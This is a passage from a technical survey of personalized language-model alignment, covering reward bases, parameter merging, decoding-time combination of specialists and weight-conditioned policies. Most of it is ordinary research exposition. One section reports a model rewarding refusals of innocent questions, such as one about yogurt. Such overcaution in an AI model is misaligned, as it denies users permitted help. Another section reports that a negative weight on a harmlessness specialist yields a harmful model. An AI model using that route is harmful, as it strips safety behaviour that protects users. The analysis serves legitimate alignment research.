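1. Take a seen user and split their comparisons into a small part for fitting and a larger part for checking.
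2. Start from w₀ and take one gradient step on the small part, which gives that user's weights.
3. Measure the loss of these weights on the larger part.
4. Adjust w₀ and the basis functions to reduce that loss.

A new user's weights come from taking one or a few such steps from the starting point w₀. Taking so few steps keeps the weights near w₀, much as a penalty would. Training selects w₀ for how well each person's reward, after the update, predicts their other choices, so w₀ need not be the average of users' weights.

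The method also gives more influence to users whose loss remains high after the step. It multiplies each user's loss ℓ by σ((ℓ − τ)/γ), where τ is a threshold set within each batch of users. In the main experiments γ is 0.5, so a loss 0.3 above the threshold gets a multiplier 1.8 times as large as a loss 0.3 below it.

The following table gives accuracy for unseen users, averaged over 20 random splits of users into seen and unseen. Cai and colleagues' headline results use embeddings from a newer reward model than most of the competing methods do, so the middle row is the fairer comparison.

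| Method | PRISM | TL;DR, 100 examples per seen user | TL;DR, 150 examples per seen user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, same embeddings | 64.9% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer embeddings | 65.2% | 69.6% | 69.8% |

With the same embeddings, the gain over a single reward model is 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 to 1.3 points on TL;DR. When the researchers fitted each PRISM user's weights without the learned starting point, accuracy fell to 63.1%, the same as LoRe and below the single reward model. For people who supply only a few answers, the main benefit of a good starting point seems to be that it keeps personalization from making accuracy worse than the single model's.

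It is less clear how much of the remaining gain comes from individual taste. During training on PRISM, each user's step uses Adam with a learning rate of 0.001. Adam's first step changes each weight by about the learning rate, so two users' rewards stay nearly identical unless the basis scores are very large. One basis function also did almost as well as two, even though a single function with a positive weight predicts the same preference for every user in every pair. Accuracy did rise when unseen users supplied more answers, so the answers contribute something. Testing every user with the unchanged starting weights would show how much, but the ablations do not include that test.

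Cai and colleagues also report accuracy for the lowest-scoring tenth of unseen users on PRISM, who averaged 37.9% with the extra weight on hard-to-fit users and 37.2% without it. Both figures are below chance, but short tests can produce such figures by luck, so they don't establish that these users have tastes opposite to the model's predictions. If the model were right 65% of the time for everyone and each person's test had ten comparisons, the lowest tenth would still average about 37%.

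Setting the threshold to single out the hardest 10% of each batch instead of the hardest 50% lowered accuracy, both overall and for the worst-served tenth of users. A high loss can come from a consistent but unusual taste, which a changed basis could accommodate, or from inconsistent answers, which no basis can predict, and the weighting treats both the same way.

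## Merging the parameters of specialized models

A fitted reward function can score answers for a user, but a language model still has to write them. Fine-tuning the model on each user's reward would take a separate reinforcement learning run for each person. With a reward basis, the developer can fine-tune one copy of the model for each basis function and combine these specialized models to suit the user. The simplest way to combine them is to average their parameters.

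### Rewarded soups

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, start K copies of a model from the same parameters and fine-tune each copy on a different reward function. This gives K specialists with parameters θ₁ to θ_K. For a user with weights λ₁ to λ_K, which are non-negative and sum to one, the merged model has the parameters

$$\theta_{\text{user}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k\,\theta_k$$

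If a parameter is 0.2 in the brevity specialist and 0.6 in the warmth specialist, a user who puts three quarters of their weight on brevity and one quarter on warmth gets 0.3. The merged model is the same size as the original and takes no longer to run.

The alternative is to mix the rewards first and train on the mixture. This takes one training run for every combination of weights the developer wants to offer. With three reward functions and weights in steps of 0.1, there are 66 combinations. Merging needs only three specialized models and also covers the weights between those steps.

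The developer can use the user weights directly as λ. Or they can try several values of λ, generate answers with each merged model, and keep the model whose answers score highest on the user's reward. With a reward basis, the developer can score the answers using the fitted reward, so the user doesn't have to answer more questions.

### Linear mode connectivity

A network's output is not linear in its parameters, so averaging the parameters of two good networks may produce a useless one. This generally happens when the two start training from different random parameters. But if both start from the same pretrained network, performance often stays high along the straight line between their parameters. Researchers call this linear mode connectivity.

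Rame and colleagues extend the idea to several rewards. Let R_k(θ) be the average reward that model θ earns on reward function k. Their working hypothesis is that for every k and every choice of λ,

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i\Big)\;\ge\;\sum_i\lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

For example, if the brevity specialist scores 0.9 on brevity and the warmth specialist scores 0.3, an equal merge should score at least 0.6.

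Nobody has proved that this holds for language models, but *Task Vector Descent* (2026) gives a plausible reason why it often does. Fine-tuned models share a long history of pretraining and differ only by a small update, though this does not guarantee that any two of them will merge safely. Distance matters because, when two specialists are close, the merged model's output is approximately the average of their outputs, with an error that grows with the square of the distance between the specialists.

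Averaging can also help when the models were trained for the same preferences. In *SALSA*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned copies of a model on the same data with different random seeds. The average reward was highest when the parameters were about midway between those of two copies, presumably because averaging cancels some of the noise in training. So a high score does not necessarily mean that a merged model is a good compromise between two tastes.

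### Averaging parameters is not optimizing the average reward

Even if the inequality above holds, a better model for the user may lie off the line between the specialists. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, illustrate this with a model that has only two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

$$r_1=-(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2,\qquad r_2=-(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2$$

The specialists are at (1, 1) and (3, −1). For a user who weights the rewards equally, the options are:

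| Method | Parameters | User's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Equal merge of the specialists | (2, 0) | −3.50 |
| Best merge of the specialists (29% and 71%) | (2.43, −0.43) | −2.86 |
| Training on the averaged reward | (2, −0.6) | −2.60 |

Both rewards are equally sensitive to x, so the best x is halfway between the specialists. But r₂ is four times as sensitive to y as r₁ is, so the best y is 80% of the way to the second specialist. Merging uses one coefficient for all parameters, so it cannot reach both the best x and the best y. Tuning λ recovers much, but not all, of the loss.

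Rame and colleagues bound what remains after choosing the best λ. They assume two quadratic rewards whose curvatures differ by a factor of at most M in every direction. If the user weights the rewards equally, and replacing either specialist by the other costs Δ on its own reward, their bound simplifies to

$$\text{gap}\;\le\;\frac{\Delta}{4}\left(\frac{M-1}{M+1}\right)^2$$

This is 3% of Δ when M is 2 and 17% when M is 10. Real rewards are roughly quadratic in the parameters only within a small region, so the bound also depends on the specialists staying close together. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that merging models that generate motion loses little because the distance between specialists is small.

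Xie and colleagues instead train each model on a mixture of the rewards, with one reward dominant. In the example, they train one model on 60% r₁ and 40% r₂, and another on the reverse. An equal merge of these models is at (2, −0.58), which is almost optimal. To find the merging coefficients for other users, the method inverts the matrix of training mixtures. For a user who cares only about r₁, the coefficients are 3 and −2, which put the merged model at about (1, 0.06) with a reward of −0.87, compared with 0 from the original specialist. Mixed training therefore improves results for users in the middle of the range but makes them somewhat worse at the extremes.

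This remedy is a change of basis, which leaves all predicted choices the same but changes which specialists the developer trains. Two bases that predict people's choices equally well can therefore produce different merged models, and the developer cannot use held-out accuracy to determine which basis merges better.

### The original experiments

In their language experiments, Rame and colleagues used LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model already tuned to follow instructions. They fine-tuned it with low-rank adapters on news summaries, summaries of Reddit posts, answers to technical questions, movie reviews and assistant conversations. They used two public reward models for each task. For summaries, one measured completeness and the other measured faithfulness to the text.

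In every task, the merged models scored above the straight line between the two specialists, as the hypothesis predicts. To compare merging with training on mixed rewards, the researchers measured the area between each method's trade-off curve and an ideal point, so a smaller area is better. The area was 0.367 for merging and 0.340 for mixed-reward training on news summaries, and 1.176 and 1.186 respectively on Reddit posts. Merging needed only two training runs for its whole curve, while mixed-reward training needed one for each point. The researchers found similar patterns in image captioning, image generation and a simulated running robot.

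The language tests were fairly easy, however. Answers were only 16 to 32 tokens long. For the assistant task, the researchers merged four specialists whose reward models differed mainly in architecture and training, and were all meant to assess whether an answer was adequate. Merging would be harder if people disagreed about what they wanted. The researchers also scored the results with the same reward models they had used for training, so the experiments show that merging can trade off these rewards, but they don't test whether users would like the answers.

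### Opposing preferences, merged on request

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, used preferences that conflict more openly. They defined three dimensions with two opposite preferences each:

| Dimension | One preference | Its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | An elementary school student can understand it | Only a PhD student in the field can understand it |
| Informativeness | Concise | Complete, with all background information |
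| Style | Friendly and funny | Unfriendly |

The researchers trained a specialist for each of the six preferences, starting from Tulu-7B, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B. A simulated user chooses one preference from each of three dimensions, which gives eight kinds of user, and the method merges the three matching specialists. No user asks for two opposites, such as friendly and unfriendly, so the method never has to merge opposing specialists. The test therefore measures how well merging combines preferences from different dimensions, some of which conflict, such as simplicity and completeness.

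For each of 50 prompts and each kind of user, a judge compared two methods' answers on each of the three preferences. A method scored 1 for each preference on which its answer won and −1 for each on which it lost, and the method with the higher total won the comparison. The win rate leaves out ties. GPT-4 judged one round and 24 crowdworkers judged another. The table shows each method's average win rate against the other five.

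| Method | GPT-4 as judge | Crowdworkers as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.0% | 42.4% |
| Model trained on one general reward | 43.6% | 46.7% |
| Original model, with the preferences in the prompt | 51.7% | 44.7% |
| Supervised training on all six preferences | 53.0% | 52.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on all eight combinations | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| Personalized soups | 55.2% | 55.3% |

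The judges disagreed about which method was best. In comparisons with the model trained on all eight combinations, merging won 53.0% of the time according to GPT-4 and 43.8% according to the crowdworkers. With at most 400 comparisons per pair of methods, the standard error is at least 2.5 points, so GPT-4's result is close to a tie. GPT-4 had also labeled the training data for the reward models, which may have favored answers that fit its own interpretation of the preferences. The crowdworkers' result therefore deserves more weight, and it suggests that merging produces somewhat lower quality than training on the combinations directly.

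Merging beat putting the preferences in the prompt, with a win rate of 62.5% among crowdworkers. But Tulu-7B was a small model even then, and a model that follows instructions better might gain less from merging. The crowdworkers also judged whether answers fitted assigned preferences, not whether they personally liked them. The researchers chose which version of each policy to test by its average reward on the same 50 prompts used for testing, which makes the results somewhat optimistic.

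### One training run per basis function

The strongest argument for merging is that it takes K training runs regardless of the number of users. The developer stores the specialized models and K numbers per user, and can rebuild any user's model from these.

Adding a preference also takes little extra training. Jang and colleagues added sassy and sarcastic styles, which raised the number of combinations from 8 to 16. Merging required two new specialists, while the competing model had to be retrained on all 16 combinations. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the merged models won 59.1% of the time. With ten preference dimensions with two options each, merging would need 20 specialists to cover 1,024 combinations.

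The amount of training needed rises with the rank, much faster for steering than for prediction. Each new linear basis function adds a few thousand parameters to the reward model, but steering with it takes another full run of reinforcement learning. Bose and colleagues tried as many as 50 basis functions for predicting choices. Merging specialists for all 50 would require 50 fine-tuned models, so it may make sense to use fewer functions for steering than for prediction.

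### Specialists that drift apart

The longer specialists train, the further they usually move from their common starting point. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, measured the effect with Qwen 3.5 models of 0.8 to 4 billion parameters. They trained specialists in mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual questions and safety, and merged all five at different stages of training. They counted each specialist's training time relative to the point where its validation loss was lowest.

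Simple averaging worked best when training stopped at 25% to 75% of that point. At five times that point, the merged models had lost 14 to 23 percentage points of accuracy on average, and up to 45 points in individual subjects. The researchers also measured the loss barrier between pairs of specialists (the highest loss on the line between them minus the average loss at its ends). The barrier grew steadily but stayed moderate, so the specialists remained fairly well connected. Kozodoi and colleagues attribute most of the damage to noise from overtrained specialists, which simple averaging passes on to the merged model.

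A method called TIES drops the smallest parameter changes and resolves sign conflicts before merging. It did better with longer training. It also preserved more of the safety specialist's effect. The 4-billion-parameter merge refused up to 68.5% of harmful requests with TIES, but at most 25.5% with simple averaging. In a personalized model, a harmlessness specialist may therefore lose much of its influence when its weight is only one fifth.

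These specialists learned from examples, so the figures may not apply to specialists trained to maximize rewards. Rame and colleagues doubled the training time for news summaries and captions and still found good merged models. The penalty for departing from the reference policy also limits how far the specialists drift. But a developer who weakens the penalty to serve people with strong preferences will push the specialists further apart.

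Whether models can be merged also depends on how they were trained. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026), some pairs of models trained from the same start by different methods could be merged without a loss barrier. But there was a sharp barrier past the midpoint of the path to a model trained by direct preference optimization, which fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. That model's longer answers inflated the measured loss, but the researchers conclude that the barrier would remain even after correcting for this. Training all specialists by the same method avoids this particular risk.

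### Rewards that conflict

Rame and colleagues found that merging did better, relative to direct training, when the rewards were similar. In captioning, direct training did better than merging when one of the two rewards was METEOR, a measure of caption quality; the model specialized for it scored worse on the other measures. In image generation, merging did well with two aesthetic rewards but fell behind once the researchers added a reward for avoiding unsafe images, because that reward tended to favor low-quality images. They give two explanations: specialists for conflicting rewards end up further apart, and the rewards' curvatures differ more, which increases the gap in their bound.

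Conflicting rewards make both merging and direct training harder, so direct training is an imperfect baseline. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, point out that training on a weighted sum of losses may not find updates that improve every objective. In some cases where merging matches direct training, both may therefore be doing poorly.

### Negative weights

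A basis with signed weights can give a user −1 on brevity, but an average has no place for such a user. The natural extension is to add weighted changes to the starting parameters θ₀:

$$\theta_{\text{user}}=\theta_0+\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,(\theta_k-\theta_0)$$

When the weights sum to one, this is the same as the earlier formula. A user with a weight of −1 on brevity and 0 elsewhere gets θ₀ − (θ₁ − θ₀), a model as far from θ₀ as the brevity specialist but in the opposite direction.

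Although reversing the sign of a reward exactly reverses the preference it represents, reversing a specialist's parameter change doesn't exactly reverse its behavior. The brevity specialist's training never tested the opposite direction, so moving that way may make answers longer or simply worse. The quadratic analysis doesn't help either, because a reward with a maximum at θ₁ has no maximum when reversed. Only the penalty for leaving the reference policy then determines where the model should stop.

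The evidence on extrapolation is mixed. Rame and colleagues tried it in captioning and concluded that negative coefficients can be used to reduce a reward deliberately. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) extrapolated from two versions of a code-writing model, one trained with stricter tests than the other, and extended the trade-off beyond what either version had reached. But Chegini and colleagues mapped rewards around three fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 and found that rewards decreased outside the triangle formed by the copies. The copies differed only in random seed, so moving outside the triangle mostly amplified noise.

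Training a second specialist for the opposite preference, as Jang and colleagues did, avoids extrapolation. This corresponds to adding −e₁ to a basis with non-negative weights, but when merging parameters it requires another training run. The developer also has to know in advance which preferences some users will want to reverse.

### Merging during training

Specialists can also be merged repeatedly during training, which keeps them from drifting far apart. In *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025) train one specialist per reward for m steps, average the parameters, restart every specialist from the average, and repeat until each has trained for T steps. With m = T, the specialists are merged only at the end, as in rewarded soups. With m = 1 and ordinary gradient steps, averaging the updated parameters is the same as taking one step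 on the averaged reward.

The researchers bound how far the final model's loss is from the best possible loss on the weighted mixture. They assume that every loss is convex in the parameters, which is not true of language models. If all specialists train at every step and m is much smaller than T, the bound is, apart from constants,

$$\frac{\Delta^{*}+(m-1)^2G^2+\lVert\theta_0-\theta^{*}\rVert^2}{T}$$

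Δ* measures how much the rewards conflict. It is the mixture's loss at the best compromise θ* minus the loss if every reward had its own best model. G is the largest gradient any reward can produce. For a fixed m, the bound shrinks as training continues. When m equals T, the middle term grows with T, so the bound does not guarantee that a single merge at the end will work.

The bound is lowest with m = 1, so only experiments can justify an intermediate value. The researchers compared the methods on three tasks, each with three equally weighted rewards. The table gives average scores, and higher is better.

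| Task | Combined reward | Rewarded soups | Repeated merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing molecules | 1.291 | 1.306 | 1.402 |
| Designing DNA sequences | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.593 |
| Summarizing Reddit posts (Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters) | 0.453 | 0.473 | 0.485 |

Repeated merging scored highest on all three tasks. For the summaries, Ghari and colleagues merged the models every 40 steps out of 160, so even a few intermediate merges may help. The comparison with the combined reward is less clear because, for summaries, they tried seven sets of merging weights for each of the two merging methods and kept the best, and their combined-reward method differed from the one in their theory.

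In repeated merging, every intermediate merge depends on the weights, so the developer has to fix them before training. This is a serious drawback for personalization, because a user with different weights would need another training run.

Rame and colleagues suggest a way to keep more of the flexibility. The developer would first train one model on all the rewards together, then train each specialist from that model and merge the specialists using each user's weights. The specialists would start from a reasonable compromise, so they would need to change less. In their captioning experiment, adding a third model, trained on an equal mixture of the rewards, to the merge of two specialists improved the results but required one extra training run.

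## Combining models while the text is generated

Averaging the specialists' parameters does not necessarily average their behavior. A developer can instead keep the specialists separate and combine their probabilities during generation. If each specialist is fully optimized for its reward, an exact formula gives the right combination of their probabilities for whole responses.

### The product rule

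Suppose each specialist π_k is the best possible policy for its basis function r_k, given a penalty of strength β for departing from the reference policy. The formula for the optimal policy, rearranged as before, gives r_k = β log(π_k/π_ref), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Applying the same formula to the weighted reward of a user with weights w_k, and substituting the expression for each r_k, gives

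$$\pi_{\text{user}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_k w_k r_k(x,y)\Big)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1-\sum_k w_k}\,\prod_k \pi_k(y\mid x)^{w_k}$$

If the weights sum to one, the reference policy cancels out, leaving the product of the specialists' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bases its method, multi-objective decoding, on this rule and derives corresponding rules for several penalties other than the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

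The table works through an example with three possible responses, a reference policy that gives them equal probability, β = 1 and equal weights.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Second reward | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| First specialist | 57% | 8% | 35% |
| Second specialist | 8% | 57% | 35% |
| Product rule | 27% | 27% | 45% |
| Average of the two probabilities | 33% | 33% | 35% |

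Response 3 has the highest weighted reward, 1.5 compared with 1 for the others. The product rule favors it because a response gets a high product only if both specialists give it a reasonable probability. Averaging the probabilities is equivalent to picking one of the two specialists at random, with equal chance, and using its response, so it often produces a response that scores 0 on one of the rewards.

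The derivation assumes that every specialist is the exact optimum for its reward, which real training only approximates, and that all specialists share the same reference policy and the same β. If specialist k was trained with a penalty of strength β_k instead, its exponent should be w_kβ_k/β. The specialists must also divide text into the same tokens, but they can differ in size and architecture, unlike models whose parameters are merged.

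### One token at a time

A language model has too many possible responses to compute the product for each one, so in practice the developer applies the rule one token at a time. This is easy to compute because it only requires a weighted sum of the specialists' log-probabilities for each possible next token, but the result is no longer exact.

Suppose that in the example, responses 1 and 2 both begin with "Yes" and response 3 begins with "Perhaps". Each specialist gives "Yes" a probability of 65%, so the token-by-token rule does too. After "Yes", the first specialist strongly favors response 1 and the second strongly favors response 2, so the rule splits the probability evenly between those responses. The three responses end up with probabilities of 33%, 33% and 35%, the same as under averaging. The preference for the compromise disappears because the specialists agree on "Yes" as the first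 token but favor different continuations.

The token-by-token rule generally has to rescale the products at every step so that they sum to 1. If the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, the total before rescaling is 1 where the specialists agree and less than 1 where they disagree. Dividing by a total below 1 raises the probabilities, so responses that pass through points of disagreement become more likely than they should be.

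Shi and colleagues simplify further by always taking the token with the highest combined score. In the example, this greedy method would start with "Yes" and never write response 3, even though response 3 is the most likely under the exact rule. They expect little loss from the shortcut in general, but list it among the limitations of their method.

### Negative weights and weights that do not sum to one

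When the weights do not sum to one, the reference policy is raised to the power 1 − Σw_k. A user with a weight of 2 on the first reward and 0 on the second gets π₁²/π_ref, the policy that training with half the penalty would have produced. A user with a weight of −1 on the first reward and 0 on the second gets π_ref²/π₁. In the example, this gives the three responses probabilities of 10%, 74% and 16%, which is exactly the optimum for the reversed reward, without training a second specialist. Reversing the specialist's parameter change is not guaranteed to produce this optimum.

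The reference policy's exponent helps keep the text sensible. Without it, a weight of −1 would leave only 1/π₁, which is largest for the text the specialist is least likely to produce, including gibberish. The factor π_ref² keeps gibberish improbable, provided that π₁ is accurate for such text. There is little reason to expect this accuracy, since the specialist rarely produced gibberish during training.

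Large weights of either sign magnify errors. Suppose one specialist gives a response 10% too much probability and another gives it 10% too little. With equal weights, the errors almost cancel. With weights of 5 and −4, the combined score is about 2.5 times too high. If every specialist's log-probability is off by at most ε for every response, the combined log-probability can be off by up to 2ε Σ|w_k|. This bound is 2ε for non-negative weights that sum to one, and 18ε for weights of 5 and −4. For non-negative weights, Shi and colleagues prove a looser bound that grows exponentially with the specialists' distance from the reference policy, but their assumptions already imply the 2ε bound. Because ε is the error for a whole response, an error of 0.01 per token can add up to 2 over 200 tokens.

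Shi and colleagues tried negative weights with two specialist models, one trained for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The weights summed to one, so the reference policy was not needed.

| Weight on helpfulness, harmlessness | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 7.28 | −8.26 | 15.54 |
| 2, −1 | 7.45 | −11.96 | 19.41 |
| 3, −2 | 8.59 | −13.47 | 22.06 |
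| 4, −3 | 8.68 | −13.78 | 22.46 |
| 5, −4 | 7.49 | −14.88 | 22.37 |

If the specialists were exact, the difference between the two scores could never shrink as the weights became more extreme. In practice, the difference rises at first and then levels off, while helpfulness falls back almost to where it started. Negative weights therefore work only over a limited range. Merging the same specialists' parameters stopped producing meaningful text sooner, once the weight on harmlessness reached −2.

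The experiment also shows a danger of signed weights. Giving a negative weight to a specialist trained to be harmless was enough to produce a harmful model, even though nobody had trained one. A developer who lets users have negative weights should make an exception for qualities like harmlessness.

### The comparison with merged parameters

In their main comparison, Shi and colleagues trained three specialists from Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. They then tested multi-objective decoding against rewarded soups on 2,000 prompts, scoring both methods by the weighted sum of the three rewards. The table shows four of the ten weightings they tried.

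| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness, humor) | Multi-objective decoding | Merged parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

Multi-objective decoding scored higher than merging for seven of the ten combinations. Merging scored higher for the other three, which all gave helpfulness a weight of at least 0.4. For every combination, merging produced answers that were more helpful but less harmless and less humorous than those from decoding. The same weights therefore seem to affect the two methods differently, which explains at least part of the difference in scores.

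The scores also leave out the penalty for departing from the reference policy. With equal weights, the humor specialist alone would score 0.66, well above both combinations, because its answers also scored fairly well on harmlessness. The combined policies may have stayed closer to the reference policy, but Shi and colleagues did not measure this for their greedy method, so the comparison does not show which method makes the better overall trade-off.

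Multi-objective decoding has a clearer advantage over merging when specialists with similar behavior have very different parameters. Reversing the signs of two matrices in an attention layer can leave a network's output unchanged, because the network multiplies them together. When Shi and colleagues did this to the last two layers of one specialist, merging performed noticeably worse. Multi-objective decoding uses only the outputs, so this change does not affect it. If specialists differ only in a final linear layer, the two methods are equivalent.

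The researchers also combined models that could not have been merged: a 7-billion-parameter coding model and two 13-billion-parameter assistants. With a weight of 0.75 on the coding model, the combination solved 45.1% of coding problems, compared with 41.7% for the coding model alone. With nearly equal weights, it solved only 22.0%, fewer than any of the three models solved alone.

Combining models during generation takes more computation than merging them beforehand, because every specialist has to process every token. With a basis of eight functions, each token needs eight passes through a network, while a merged model needs one. If the specialists are low-rank adapters on the same model, storing them takes little extra memory, but they still need eight passes.

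### Estimating where a partial answer leads

Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *MAVIS*, avoid training a full specialist for each reward. They leave the language model unchanged and train a small value model for each objective, which estimates the reward that an unfinished answer will eventually receive. At each step, the method takes the most probable next tokens under the reference policy and adjusts their probabilities:

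$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_k w_k V_k(s,a)\Big)$$

Here, s is the prompt and the text so far, a is a possible next token, and V_k(s, a) is the value model's estimate for objective k after adding that token.

The estimate depends on which policy writes the rest of the answer. If the reference policy writes it, a promising beginning gets a low value when its best continuations are rare. Carleton and colleagues therefore train each value model in rounds. In each round, they generate answers that branch at random points, fit the value model to the average final reward of each branch, and use that model to guide the next round of answers. They prove that every round improves the policy, but the proof assumes exact values and a somewhat different mathematical setting.

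The token-by-token error remains even with perfect value models. For a single objective, the best achievable value of a beginning, including the penalty, is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r_k/β) over the reference policy's continuations. In the three-response example, "Yes" has a value of 1.43 on both rewards and "Perhaps" has 1.5, although no single response starting with "Yes" does well on both. The formula again gives "Yes" a probability of 65%, because each value is calculated as if the rest of the answer will serve only that objective.

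Values based on the reference policy do not have this problem, because average rewards under one fixed policy can be added. In the example, "Yes" averages 1 on each reward, and the formula gives "Yes" 55% and "Perhaps" 45%, the same as the exact rule. So retraining makes the values more accurate for each objective on its own, but can make their sum too high when objectives conflict.

Carleton and colleagues compared the methods with equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, using a 72-billion-parameter language model as the judge. The table shows how often the judge preferred the value-guided answers.

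| Compared with | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective decoding | 56.5% | 59.5% |
| Rewarded soups | 67.5% | 62% |
| One model with the weights in its prompt | 35.5% | 62% |

Each figure comes from 100 prompts, each judged in both orders, so the standard error is around 5 points. The advantage over rewarded soups is fairly clear, but the advantage over multi-objective decoding with the smaller model could be due to chance. The comparison may also favor the value-guided method, because the researchers kept adding training rounds until that method beat the other methods' average reward on the test prompts without departing further from the reference policy.

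Adding an objective requires only one new small value model. But each value model must score several candidate tokens at every step. Carleton and colleagues also acknowledge that training is more complex than fine-tuning a specialist model for each objective, and may take longer.

### Decoding for the worst-served objective

All these methods need the user's weights. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, consider the case where nobody knows them. Their method looks for the policy that does best under the least favorable weights:

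$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{w}\;\;\lambda\sum_k w_k V_k(\pi)\;-\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The weights are non-negative and sum to one, V_k(π) is the expected reward on objective k, and λ plays the role of 1/β. Finding the least favorable weights is a convex problem, so a simple iterative search can solve it. In practice, the method repeats four steps:

1. Sample 16 possible continuations of 16 tokens each from the reference policy.
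2. Estimate each continuation's value on every objective.
3. Start from equal weights and gradually shift weight towards the objectives with low values.
4. Append the continuation with the highest weighted value.

For a reward basis, this means protecting the worst-off user among those whose reward functions lie in the convex hull of the basis functions. In the three-response example, the least favorable weights are equal by symmetry, so the exact solution is the same as the product rule's, with probabilities of 27%, 27% and 45%.

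But the result depends on where each reward has its zero, which the Bradley–Terry model leaves arbitrary. If the developer adds 1 to every score on the first reward, the preferences it implies stay the same, but scores on the second reward are now lower by comparison. With λ = 1, the least favorable weighting then falls entirely on the second reward, and the probabilities become 8%, 57% and 35%. Before using this method with a learned basis, a developer has to decide which scores on the different reward functions count as equally good.

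Son and colleagues tested the method on helpfulness and harmlessness with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. On worst-case reward, rewarded soups and multi-objective decoding both did worse than value-guided decoding with fixed equal weights. They also had GPT-4o judge both qualities and counted how often the worse of the two beat the reference model's. The robust method won 59.1% of the time and decoding with equal weights won 57.6%, so most of the benefit came from using value models to guide decoding rather than from the robust weighting.

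The robust method took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, compared with 3.14 for the same procedure with fixed weights and 0.32 for ordinary generation. Searching for the weights therefore adds little time, but sampling and scoring 16 candidates makes generation about ten times slower. Son and colleagues recovered the ordinary speed by training a model on answers from the robust method, and this model won 57.9% of the time.

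### One policy that reads the weights

A developer can also avoid combining models by training a single policy to follow weights written in its prompt. A user's fitted weights then become an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, the developer varies the weights in the prompt and rewards each answer according to them.

The choice of training weights matters. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, found that concentrating on balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humor and helpfulness, it made the policy give similar answers whatever the weights. Their method, MAESTRO, therefore adjusts the distribution of weights during training. It alternates between two steps:

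1. Generate answers under various weights and shift the distribution towards the weights for which the policy scores worst.
2. Draw new weights from the updated distribution and improve the policy by reinforcement learning on the weighted reward.

The researchers compared methods on Llama-2-7B using 11 combinations of weights on harmlessness and helpfulness. The next table gives the training time on one type of processor and the average and lowest weighted rewards across the combinations. Rewards-in-Context fine-tunes a model on answers labeled with their rewards, and Panacea builds the weights into the model's adapters.

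| Method | Training, GPU hours | Average reward | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 18.53 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Bone Soups, without extrapolation | at least 18.78 | 1.12 | 0.41 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 1.32 | 0.76 |

Training a separate model for each of the 11 combinations took 101.94 GPU hours. Lee, Cho and Park did not test multi-objective decoding, but it uses the same kind of specialists as rewarded soups, so training should take a similar amount of compute. MAESTRO also takes little compute to run, because it needs only one pass through one model for each token.

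MAESTRO's advantage depends on the task. For summaries, Bone Soups' lowest reward was higher than MAESTRO's, and both Bone Soups and Panacea had a higher average reward. The two rewards in that task ranked answers almost independently, so there was little conflict between them. When the researchers replaced one of them with a different reward model, also nearly independent of the one they kept, MAESTRO gave almost the same answers whatever the weights.

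High reward can also come from flaws in the reward model. On a second dataset, the harmlessness reward model gave high scores to refusals of innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. This problem affected every method because all of them learned from the same rewards. Reward models not used in training penalized these refusals, but MAESTRO still did better than the other methods under them.

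The evidence on whether a policy can learn to follow written weights is mixed. An earlier method, MO-ODPO, beat value-guided decoding with the smaller model in tests by Carleton and colleagues, but they found that it responded poorly to changes in the weights. Lee, Cho and Park also found that its answers hardly varied on Llama-2-7B, and suggest that the method works only if the starting model already varies its answers enough. A MAESTRO policy trained only on harmlessness and helpfulness also followed weights on humor and helpfulness, covering a range four to five times as wide as the untrained model did with the same prompts.

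This transfer relied on objectives with familiar names. A learned basis function may have no accurate name, so a developer would probably have to train the policy on it directly. Removing the descriptions of the objectives from the prompt reduced MAESTRO's range, even though their names remained. The experiments also had at most three objectives, while a basis of eight functions has many more combinations of weights to cover. The training weights were all non-negative and summed to one, so the experiments don't show how the policy would respond to a negative weight such as "−50% brief".

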